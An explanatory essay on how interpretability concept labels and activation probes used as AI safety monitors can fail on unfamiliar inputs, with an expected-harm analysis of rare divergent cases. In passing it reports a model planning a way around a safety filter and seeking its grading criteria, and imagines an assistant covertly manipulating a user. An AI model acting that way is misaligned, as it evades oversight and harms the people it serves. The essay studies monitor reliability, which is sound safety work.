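# Why the rare inputs where concept labels diverge matter most for AI safety

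## What a concept label is and what testing it can show

A concept label is a word or phrase, such as "deception" or "manipulation", that researchers attach to a pattern of activity inside an AI model. Labels are used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A developer who has found the pattern for "deception" can watch for it while the model runs, or search old records for times it appeared.

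Monitoring a model through concept labels works only as well as the labels match the patterns they name. Researchers check the match on a set of test inputs, and it often looks good. The worry for AI safety is that the decisions that could do the most damage will come up in unfamiliar situations, many of which advanced AI will create, and that nobody has checked the match there.

### How a pattern gets its word

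A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the model's internal activations. Researchers can easily record these numbers, but a single number rarely means anything a person could name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which studies models that control robots, attributes this to superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers if each concept is active only occasionally. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

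The most common tool for pulling the concepts apart is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to keep the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping almost all entries of f at zero. The list f typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 entries, and fewer than 1% of them are above zero on any one input. Each entry is a feature, a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A feature "fires" when its entry is above zero. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized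 commercial model.

The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild lists of numbers using few features at a time, without reference to manipulation or any other human idea. The features it learns depend on the text used in training. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats had one.

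Someone has to label each feature afterwards. In the original procedure, a person reads the passages on which the feature fired most strongly and writes down what they share. Kim and colleagues give two easy examples. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is labelled "mathematics", and one that fires on "freind" and "adress" is labelled "spelling mistakes". People cannot do this for hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers began using language models instead. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons (the network's basic units) in GPT-2, an older model. A little over 1,000 of those labels scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's test, where the top score is 1.

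Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of the procedure that others have since reused. It has three steps:

1. The researchers run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature they show a language model, the "explainer", 40 passages of 32 tokens with the firing tokens marked, and the explainer writes a short phrase.
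3. A "scorer", also a language model, sees the phrase and fresh passages and has to tell which of them make the feature fire.

Writing the phrases costs about $200 per million features. The choice of passages in the second step affects the phrases considerably. When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it wrote specific phrases that described those examples well but missed much of the weaker firing. When it saw examples from the whole range, the phrases could become too broad to be informative. Kim and colleagues raise the more basic problem that there are no known correct labels to compare against. One language model writes the label and another grades it, and different explainers often write contradictory labels for the same feature.

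Probes work in the opposite direction and start from the word. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as "this request is harmful", from a model's activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained one for deception on 306 true statements. The model met each statement twice, once under the instruction that it was an honest assistant and once under the instruction that it was a deceptive one. The researchers cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and recorded the activations on what remained. Their simplest probe is the difference between two averages,

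θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation under the deceptive instruction and μ⁻ the mean under the honest one. The probe scores a new text by how far its activations point in the direction θ.

Probes take little extra compute to run, since the model has already computed the activations, and they are in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes Google DeepMind uses to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A score above a threshold triggers a safeguard. The paper also describes probes as fragile when the kind of input changes, for example from short texts to long ones.

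Researchers choose a probe's label before training it and label an autoencoder feature after finding it, but choosing the label first does not guarantee that it is more reliable. Training rewards the probe for detecting anything that separates the two sets of examples, which may differ from the concept named in the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that deception probes have relied on accidental correlations and flagged honest answers.

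### What a test of a label measures

To test a label, researchers run a set of inputs through the model and compare the feature's response to each one with the response the label requires. The test distribution is the range of inputs they draw from and how often each occurs. The tested agreement is the share of inputs in the set on which the response matches the label. The sets are small. To compare ways of writing labels, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that made a feature fire and 100 that did not. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 50 of each, and labelled and scored 540 features for about $50.

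Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Bajwa and Poesio define it as the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example that has the property than to a randomly chosen example that lacks it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold, but a probe with an excellent AUROC can still raise far too many or too few alarms in use.

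Any such score depends as much on the test set as on the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports separate figures for two kinds of passage on which the feature is silent, random ones and "harder negatives", on which a similar feature fires. Suppose a feature tracks surgery but a language model has labeled it "medicine". The label will do well against random passages about football or tax, but badly against passages about pharmacies, which are medicine but not surgery.

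Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, define a label E as correct for a neuron if the neuron fires on all the texts that E picks out and on no others. The label can therefore be wrong in two ways: the neuron may fail to fire on a text in that set, or it may fire on a text outside it. Because the set is infinite, any experiment can test only a finite sample of it.

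They also showed how a bad label can get a perfect mark. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" and the neuron fires only on "2000", so that half of the label is wrong. OpenAI's test used ten passages, five with the strongest firing and five at random. The strongest five all contain "2000". The fault can only come to light if "2001" turns up among the random five, and if a share p of all passages contains it, the chance of that is

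1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If there is one such passage in 10,000, the test misses the fault about 1,999 times out of 2,000. Huang and colleagues therefore based their test inputs on each label's meaning instead of drawing them from general text. They tested a sample of 300 labels that OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or higher. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the inputs on which the neuron fired.

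Better sampling catches faults of this sort, but even a perfect score on a finite set of inputs is compatible with any behaviour outside it. Extending the result requires assuming that other inputs resemble the tested ones. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary inputs, those of a kind that is common in use and well represented in testing. It has much less support for novel inputs, those of a kind that testing left out or almost left out. Training does not provide the missing support. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) concludes that a sparse autoencoder's objective gives no explicit guarantee about its features outside the training distribution. Bajwa and Poesio hold that a good score on familiar data cannot show whether a probe has learned a behaviour or something correlated with it.

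Testers can rule out a rival reading only after somebody has thought of it, and only if they have examples where the two readings give different answers. Bajwa and Poesio also trained a probe for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. A probe could score well by detecting agreement of any kind, so 29% of their non-sycophantic examples show the model agreeing with a user who is right. A probe that has learned only agreement would misclassify these examples.

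### The feature called "manipulating the user"

Developers already rely on labels of this kind. In its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it monitored the model's features during training. An automated pipeline used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour. The company then flagged episodes in which a feature fired more strongly than in 99% of a comparison set. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model was searching a file system for the criteria for grading its work. The episode was worth finding, although it is not obvious that the model was manipulating anyone.

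Reviewers also had to discard groups of episodes in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing a character who invoked it. In another episode, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and features for "policy violation" and secrecy fired as the model planned a way around the filter. Anthropic thinks these features tracked the act of getting around a check and did not show that the model regarded the act as wrong. Most people who see "policy violation" on a monitor would probably assume that the model also regarded the act as wrong.

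In a hypothetical example, a feature in an AI assistant is labeled "manipulating the user". In tests, it fires when the assistant flatters the user, makes up a deadline or threatens them, and does not fire when the assistant gives a plain argument. The label matches the feature's behavior almost perfectly in these tests, and the developer uses the feature as an alarm.

There are at least two things the feature could be tracking. One is influence that the person would reject if they understood how it worked, which is roughly what people mean by manipulation. Another is text that resembles the tricks people already know. The two go together in almost everything humans have written, because humans who manipulate each other mostly use flattery, pressure and threats. Both readings therefore predict the same result on every test.

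Now suppose that the assistant is advising a woman on whether to sell her late mother's house, and that it can predict her reactions very well. It works out which true statements, in which order and at what time of day, are most likely to lead her to sell, and then makes those statements. It never lies to her, and its tone stays calm. She would be appalled if she saw how it had chosen what to say. The feature fires under the first reading of its label. Under the second, the conversation does not set off the alarm because it looks like good, plain advice.

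If the second reading is right, this conversation is a divergent input, meaning that a feature or probe responds to it differently than it should, given what humans mean by the label. A tester who knows about such conversations can add them to the test set, but needs a system that can steer people this well and a way to decide which of its conversations count as manipulation and which as ordinary persuasion. People may well disagree about how to classify them.

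### The argument in steps

1. Researchers accept a concept label because a feature or probe responded as the label requires on a finite set of inputs.
2. High tested agreement is compatible with several accounts of what the feature tracks, and these accounts come apart only on inputs that the test set lacks.
3. The decisions with the highest stakes, where a mistake would cost the most, arise disproportionately on novel inputs.
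4. Advanced AI adds to the supply of divergent inputs. It creates situations that no tester had seen, and a system that optimises hard for a result can end up in the cases where label and feature part.
5. Developers cannot close the gap by testing, because they cannot fully stage the most dangerous situations in advance.
6. Expected harm weighs each kind of input by its stakes as well as by its frequency, so a rare kind can outweigh all the common ones.

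The inputs where concept labels diverge may account for most of the danger that a label is supposed to guard against, and agreement in testing is poor evidence about those inputs.

The main objection to prioritizing rare inputs is that most of what AI systems do, including the harmful things, happens on ordinary inputs, where repeated testing can show how reliable labels are. Many common errors can together do more harm than a few unusual ones, and working on the unusual ones leaves less time for the common ones.

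The argument's premises are all consistent with a label that is right 99.9% of the time. The first two steps are hard to dispute, given how the tests work. People mostly disagree about the third and fifth, because a rare mismatch would be a minor defect if novel inputs were no more dangerous than ordinary ones, or if developers could test the dangerous ones in advance.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that "edge cases, and how a system responds to them, are often where risks arise". They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its internal parts. They point out that a modern model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. An explanation that short keeps the main patterns but drops the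 exceptions, which much of the model's complexity is there to handle. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that looking for explanations leads learners towards general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. As an example, they cite a 2021 paper on the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron showed a compelling pattern that disappeared when the researchers switched to another dataset.

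Sharkey and colleagues are far more hopeful about the field but have a related concern. They write that unless interpretability methods have to compete with other tools on real tasks, researchers may drift towards methods that work only in the best case and on simple problems.

The essay gives a reason to expect that explanations will miss edge cases, and the BERT result illustrates it. The essay also claims that the risks lie in those cases, but it offers no measurement to support this. The objection applies to the methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott dislike, but also to representation engineering, which they recommend. Representation engineering looks for meaning in activity across many neurons at once and uses it to make models more honest, among other things. "Honest" is a concept label too, and researchers can only check it on a finite set of examples.

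## How well labels have held on unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Hiscott gave no measurements for their claim about edge cases, but several other groups have tested whether labels still fit when a model's inputs change. Some swapped text for images or English for Serbian. Others took a probe that worked on one set of requests and ran it on another. The results range from nearly full transfer to total failure.

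### Features across images, languages and alphabets

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, but some of the resulting features also fired on images. One fired on both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, when the model read the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Korean and Greek. A feature for errors in computer code fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

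The step from text to images was smaller than it sounds, because images were new only to the autoencoder. Claude 3 Sonnet could already process them, so it had presumably learned in training to connect pictures of the bridge with its name. Templeton and colleagues had also picked these features because they were easy to interpret.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* mainly tested whether the concept is present when the feature fires. For each of four features, another model graded about 1,000 passages that had made the feature fire, and the passages matched the label well where the firing was strong. The paper also discusses whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, which it calls sensitivity, but it had no rigorous way to measure this at scale. A safety monitor depends heavily on sensitivity, because nobody investigates when the feature doesn't fire.

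In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Serbian to test sensitivity. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without losing anything. The two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning, so a feature that tracks meaning should respond the same way to both.

Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and prepared each one in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Karne paired each version with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts in all. The model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, with autoencoders of 16,384 features at each layer.

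The first half of the study ignored the labels and compared whole sets of features. If A is the set of features that fire on one text and B the set that fire on another, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Changing only the script of a Serbian sentence left an average overlap of 0.73. Rewording an English sentence left 0.63, and going from Serbian to Russian in the same script left 0.50. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it share only their meaning, and they still overlapped by 0.39 on average and by 0.57 at the best layer. The baseline for unrelated sentences was 0.13. The model clearly has features that respond to something like meaning, as Templeton and colleagues had thought.

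In the second half, Karne tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features that many researchers consult. Karne kept only features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", rather than spelling or script. If the label is right, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. The table gives the share of cases in which it did not.

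| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53 the features missed Serbian 30.1% of the time, averaged over its two scripts, about four times the rate for reworded English. At layer 16 the ratio was only about 1.4. There was also no detectable difference between the two scripts at layer 16, but at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. The sentences are the same in both scripts, so meaning cannot account for that difference.

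Karne's explanation is that features work best on the forms of language that the model saw most in training. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in a large public archive, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbians use Latin letters more than Cyrillic ones. Miss rates rise as the forms get rarer. The labels don't show this pattern. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

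The figure of four times needs qualification. Karne chose features because they worked in English and Russian. This favors those two languages, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem. Karne also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss. A more general feature may also have fired in place of the missing one, in which case the model had not lost the concept.

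Karne also inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences that the feature had missed. In the other cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the concept. For instance, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. So perhaps four in ten of the misses are cases where the label was already wrong in English, rather than failures to detect the concept in Serbian. That is also a problem for someone relying on the label. The sample is small, and Karne judged it alone, knowing which script each miss came from.

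### Probes for harmful requests

Probes have failed more severely than that. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in seven open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. On new requests from the collections used in training, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. The researchers then trained probes on one harmless and one harmful collection and tested them on three others.

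The paper summarises the result as a fall in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell much further on harmful requests than on harmless ones. It fell by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The best probe still recognised 43% of the requests in one of the two harmful-request collections, and the worst recognised none. The probes had started to label almost all requests harmless, which is more dangerous in a safeguard than wrongly flagging harmless requests.

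Part of the collapse in accuracy may come from the threshold. A threshold that suits the training collections can be too high or too low for new ones, even if harmful requests still tend to score higher than harmless ones. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much of that ordering survived. But a developer who has already set the threshold and deployed the probe gets the same errors either way.

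Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They first built a classifier that only counts words and short phrases in the text. On familiar data it was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%, so a high score there requires little beyond vocabulary. Next they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests as harmful, with an accuracy of 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

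The probes had largely learned the typical phrasing of requests in harmful-request collections. Within such a collection, that phrasing and harm nearly always occur together, so the label "harmful request" looks right. The training data may have made this easier. The harmless set, Alpaca, consists of instructions, while one of the harmful sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, as its name suggests. A probe could do well on this data by distinguishing questions from instructions, and would then label a harmful instruction harmless.

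Better training data seems to help a good deal. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on six collections of requests and tested them on a seventh, holding out each collection in turn, across nine models. The best probe that read a single layer fell from an AUROC of 0.941 on familiar data to 0.842 on the held-out collections. A probe that combined evidence from all layers fell from 0.955 to 0.898. These drops are probably milder both because six collections contain more kinds of phrasing than one and because a misplaced threshold does not lower AUROC.

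Scores varied widely around these averages. The single-layer probes reached 0.975 when the unfamiliar collection was XSTest, a set of carefully matched safe and unsafe prompts, but 0.751 when it was ToxicChat, which comes from real users. On the three collections that Sim and Park had marked as hard in advance, the multi-layer probe caught only 29% of harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless ones.

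Their most useful finding is that how well a probe holds up on unfamiliar inputs depends on how its boundary is drawn. One method optimises the boundary to separate the training examples as well as possible, while a cruder one uses only the average activation of each class. On the training collections, the optimised boundary separated the classes about 2.6 times as widely as the averages did. On the unfamiliar collection, it kept only 43% of that separation, while the averages kept all of theirs. On the three hard collections, the averages did best.

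The optimised boundary presumably fit quirks of the training collections. A developer who chose between the two methods by their agreement on the tested inputs would have picked the one that did worse on the hardest unfamiliar requests.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

The best results on unfamiliar inputs come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025). Its probes are trained to detect conversations in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical or investment advice. The researchers trained them on about 8,000 synthetic messages, which GPT-4o generated in four languages and several tones. They generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations in pairs, and removed messages that could be classified by simply counting giveaway words like "minor" or "trivial".

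The six other datasets used to test the probes included real chatbot conversations, medical records and posts about mental health. The probes' average AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was about 0.92. This is roughly as good as using a medium-sized language model as the monitor, and it takes about a millionth of the computation. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse on the same data, so the probes must have learned something beyond vocabulary. Wang and colleagues had found that word counts nearly matched their own probes, but they tested on familiar data, where both methods had the same easy clues.

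With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe still caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that needs more compute. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost every alternative, and the researchers do not know why. Single words could also mislead the probes. The probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency", and it failed to flag a request that mentioned "responsible money laundering".

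The test sets were also easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded conversations that it rated near the middle of the scale or with low confidence. The scores therefore cover clear cases, but a probe and its label are most likely to disagree on unclear ones. As few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting improved the probe noticeably. This is encouraging for ordinary deployment, where a hospital, for example, could collect that many in an afternoon. It doesn't help with kinds of situations that have not happened yet, because there are no examples to collect.

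In October 2026 Bajwa and Poesio trained high-stakes probes on part of the same data, using a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their five probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data. On Anthropic-HH, a set of real chatbot conversations that McKenzie and colleagues had also used, every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28. The type of probe that McKenzie and colleagues preferred, which learns how much weight to give each token, dropped from 0.996 to 0.755, whereas it had reached about 0.96 on the 70-billion-parameter model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 8B version detected 94% of high-stakes examples on familiar data and 7% on Anthropic-HH.

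Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible explanation. But McKenzie and colleagues had measured the effect of size, and it was small. Averaged over the six datasets, their probe scored 0.887 on the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.913 on a 27-billion-parameter one and 0.916 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The score on the smallest model was about 0.03 lower than on the largest, while the gap on Anthropic-HH is about 0.2.

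An average over six datasets could in principle hide a collapse on one of them. To see how likely this is, one can work out what the other five datasets must have averaged. For the large model the answer is

(6 × 0.916 − 0.96) / 5 ≈ 0.907

and for the small model, if it had really scored 0.755 on Anthropic-HH in the 2025 experiment, it would be

(6 × 0.887 − 0.755) / 5 ≈ 0.913

The small model would have had to do slightly better than the large one on everything else, which is hard to believe if size is what matters. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not support the size explanation either. In all four comparisons, their probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama recognised fewer unfamiliar harmful requests than their probes on the 8-billion-parameter version.

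The two setups differed in other ways. Bajwa and Poesio used 1,500 examples of each class, ran the model at reduced numerical precision, and excluded the formatting tokens that mark where a message begins and ends from the probe's input. They also read a layer about 60% of the way through the model, while McKenzie and colleagues read one at about 40%. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time. Such choices may decide whether a probe transfers, which is worrying because a score of 0.996 on familiar data did not reveal the problem.

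The drop was smaller where the new inputs looked more like the old ones. Bajwa and Poesio trained their sycophancy probes on claims about subjects such as cities and companies, then tested them on arithmetic, using the same sentence template for both. The best probe's score fell from 0.976 to 0.879, but the share of sycophantic replies it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 86% to 20%. They did not separately check how the probes scored honest agreement, so part of the remaining success may come from detecting agreement of any kind.

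### Predicting behaviour before the inputs arrive

In all these studies, the researchers needed the unfamiliar inputs to find out what a probe or feature would do on them. Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs from its internals on old ones would be much more useful. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), using 270 very small models that classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid.

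The researchers chose training data on which two rules give the same answers. Under the first rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the second, the brackets must also nest properly. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both. The string ")(" passes only the first, and the researchers left strings like it out of training. A model's answers on familiar strings therefore could not show which rule it was using, just as tests with ordinary flattery and threats cannot show which reading of "manipulating the user" is correct.

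All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they disagreed about the new ones. Some counted brackets, some checked the nesting, and a small third group looked only at whether the first bracket was an opening one. The third group could not have been relying on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models later learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a mechanism with no detectable effect in testing can take over when the inputs change.

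The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. In some models, certain heads tracked the points in a string where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which the nesting rule forbids. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. A similar pattern predicted the behaviour of 79 small models that turn English statements into questions. The models' internals therefore contained information about their future behaviour that their answers did not.

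Descriptions of individual heads held up less well. A quarter of the heads of the most common type changed what they attended to on the new strings. When the researchers disabled heads by forcing them to spread their attention evenly, models with heads of this type followed the nesting rule more closely. The heads had therefore been making the models follow the rule less closely, even though they signalled its presence. On familiar strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so an experimenter who tested only those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

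Li and colleagues see the same fragility in research on larger models, citing later work which found that a feature that steers a model on one kind of text may not steer it on another. Their own success will be hard to repeat on such models because they knew the two candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models to learn which pattern went with which rule. A developer usually has one large model and no list of the rules it might be following.

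### How close these tests come to a catastrophe

As in these experiments, an AI system making a catastrophic decision would probably be processing inputs that differ from those on which anyone had checked the labels. Karne's results suggest that features get less reliable as inputs get rarer in training. If that trend continues, features would be even less reliable in a situation that nobody has ever been in, but the results cover only four forms of three languages, which is not much to extrapolate from.

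These experiments varied the language, dataset or format of the inputs, but not the stakes. For example, failing to recognise a skier in Cyrillic text would have had no consequences. Even the probes for high-stakes conversations were applied to text that only described serious matters, and such text made up half of their test data and appeared throughout their training data. None of the studies compared higher-stakes and lower-stakes inputs that were equally familiar. The results are therefore evidence that labels can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and they apply to dangerous inputs only to the extent that those are also unfamiliar.

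The experiments were also easier than a real catastrophe because the researchers knew the right answers. A translated sentence keeps its meaning, and a request for help with a bomb is harmful whichever collection it comes from. The case of the woman selling her mother's house has no agreed answer.

Some of the failures were avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single pair of collections, and a developer guarding against a disaster would use many more. Sim and Park used more varied training data, as did McKenzie and colleagues, and their probes' performance fell much less. But variety did not prevent every failure. McKenzie and colleagues put considerable effort into their data and still cannot explain what went wrong with the mental health posts.

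## How rare inputs can dominate expected harm

Labels tend to fail more often as inputs get less familiar, but unfamiliar inputs are also rare. A label that fails on one input in a million may still be worth fixing if each failure does enough harm, and the usual tests of labels don't measure that harm.

### Frequency, divergence and stakes

Suppose an AI system consults a label on every input, for example to decide whether to raise an alarm. For each kind of input x, the harm to expect depends on three numbers:

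- f(x) is the frequency, the share of all inputs that are of this kind.
- d(x) is the chance of divergence, the share of inputs of this kind that are divergent.
- s(x) is the stakes, the cost of making the wrong decision.

The expected harm per input is the sum of their products over all kinds of input:

H = Σ f(x) · d(x) · s(x)

This assumes that a divergent input always leads to a wrong decision. If a second safeguard catches half the errors on one kind of input, the harm from that kind is half as large.

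The frequencies add up to 1, so H is the average of d times s. If E stands for an average over all inputs, this average splits into two parts:

H = E[d · s] = E[d] · E[s] + Cov(d, s)

The covariance, Cov(d, s), is the average of (d − E[d]) · (s − E[s]). It is positive if the label tends to fail where failures do more harm, and negative if the reverse is true.

Tested agreement estimates 1 − E[d], which does not account for the stakes, so two labels with the same tested agreement can lead to very different amounts of harm.

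The worry about novel inputs is that divergence and stakes both rise with novelty, which would make their covariance large and positive. The experiments with unfamiliar languages and datasets support the claim about divergence, but they did not vary the stakes. The covariance could also be negative if developers put most of their effort into the requests that frighten them most, such as those about bombs, because their labels may then be most reliable where the stakes are highest. Developers can only prepare in this way for dangers that somebody has thought of.

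### An invented example

Suppose one in a million inputs is novel and the rest are ordinary. The label fails on one in 10,000 ordinary inputs, and each failure causes one unit of harm. It fails on 30% of novel inputs, and each failure causes 10,000 units of harm.

| Kind of input | Frequency | Chance of divergence | Cost of a failure | Expected harm per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
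| Novel | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 0.003 |

The novel inputs account for thirty times as much expected harm as the ordinary inputs. But they hardly affect how reliable the label looks, because they raise its overall chance of divergence only from 0.0001 to 0.0001003.

The covariance makes up about 97% of the harm. The average stakes are about 1.01, so the product of the two averages is only about 0.0001. The other 0.003 or so of the 0.0031 total comes from the covariance.

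If one input in a million is novel, a service that handles 100 million inputs a day would receive 100 novel ones daily. The label would fail on about 30 of them, causing 300,000 units of harm, and on about 10,000 ordinary inputs, causing 10,000 units. A random sample of the failures would probably include only ordinary inputs.

Tested agreement can also mislead a developer choosing between labels. Suppose a second label in the example fails twice as often as the first on ordinary inputs, at a rate of 0.0002, but only 3% of the time on novel ones. Its overall agreement is lower, at 99.98% instead of 99.99%, but its expected harm is 0.0002 + 0.0003 = 0.0005, about a sixth of the first label's. Sim and Park found a similar pattern in a real case, where the boundary that best separated the familiar requests did worse on the hardest unfamiliar ones.

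### The break-even point

All these numbers are made up, so it matters how far they could change before the conclusion does. Write o for ordinary and n for novel. Novel inputs cause more harm than ordinary ones if f_n · d_n · s_n is greater than f_o · d_o · s_o, which means

s_n / s_o > (f_o / f_n) · (d_o / d_n) ≈ 1,000,000 × (0.0001 / 0.3) ≈ 333

A failure on a novel input therefore has to cost more than about 333 times as much as a failure on an ordinary one. If an ordinary failure wastes $10 of a reviewer's time, the break-even point is about $3,300. A single successful cyberattack could easily cost more.

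The result depends heavily on the label's failure rate on ordinary inputs, and 0.0001 is far lower than any rate the published experiments report. At a more realistic 1%, the break-even ratio is about 33,000. If each failure on a novel input did 10,000 units of harm, those failures would together do less than a third as much harm as the ordinary ones. So the case for concentrating on novel inputs is weaker for today's probes than for the near-perfect labels in the example, and it gets stronger as developers improve their labels on ordinary inputs. Ordinary failures may also do more harm than they seem to if their effects accumulate.

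The 30% failure rate for novel inputs matters less. It is close to the rate at which Karne's features missed Serbian sentences in a late layer of the model, although those sentences were about everyday subjects. The break-even ratio would still be 100 if the label failed on every novel input, and it would be a million if the label failed on novel inputs no more often than on ordinary ones.

People can also abuse the formula by assuming a disaster big enough to make a rare case dominate. An input that comes up once in a trillion times contributes the same 0.003 if a failure on it causes 10 billion units of harm. The result is only as reliable as the evidence for the least certain number in the calculation. For novel inputs, that number could be the frequency, the chance of divergence or the amount of harm, and random testing provides little evidence about any of them.

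### What a clean test record can show

If a label fails at rate r, it passes n random tests in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without a single death. Under it, a surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 1%. Similarly, a label that gives the right answer on 100 passages could still be wrong 3% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 passages with no failures.

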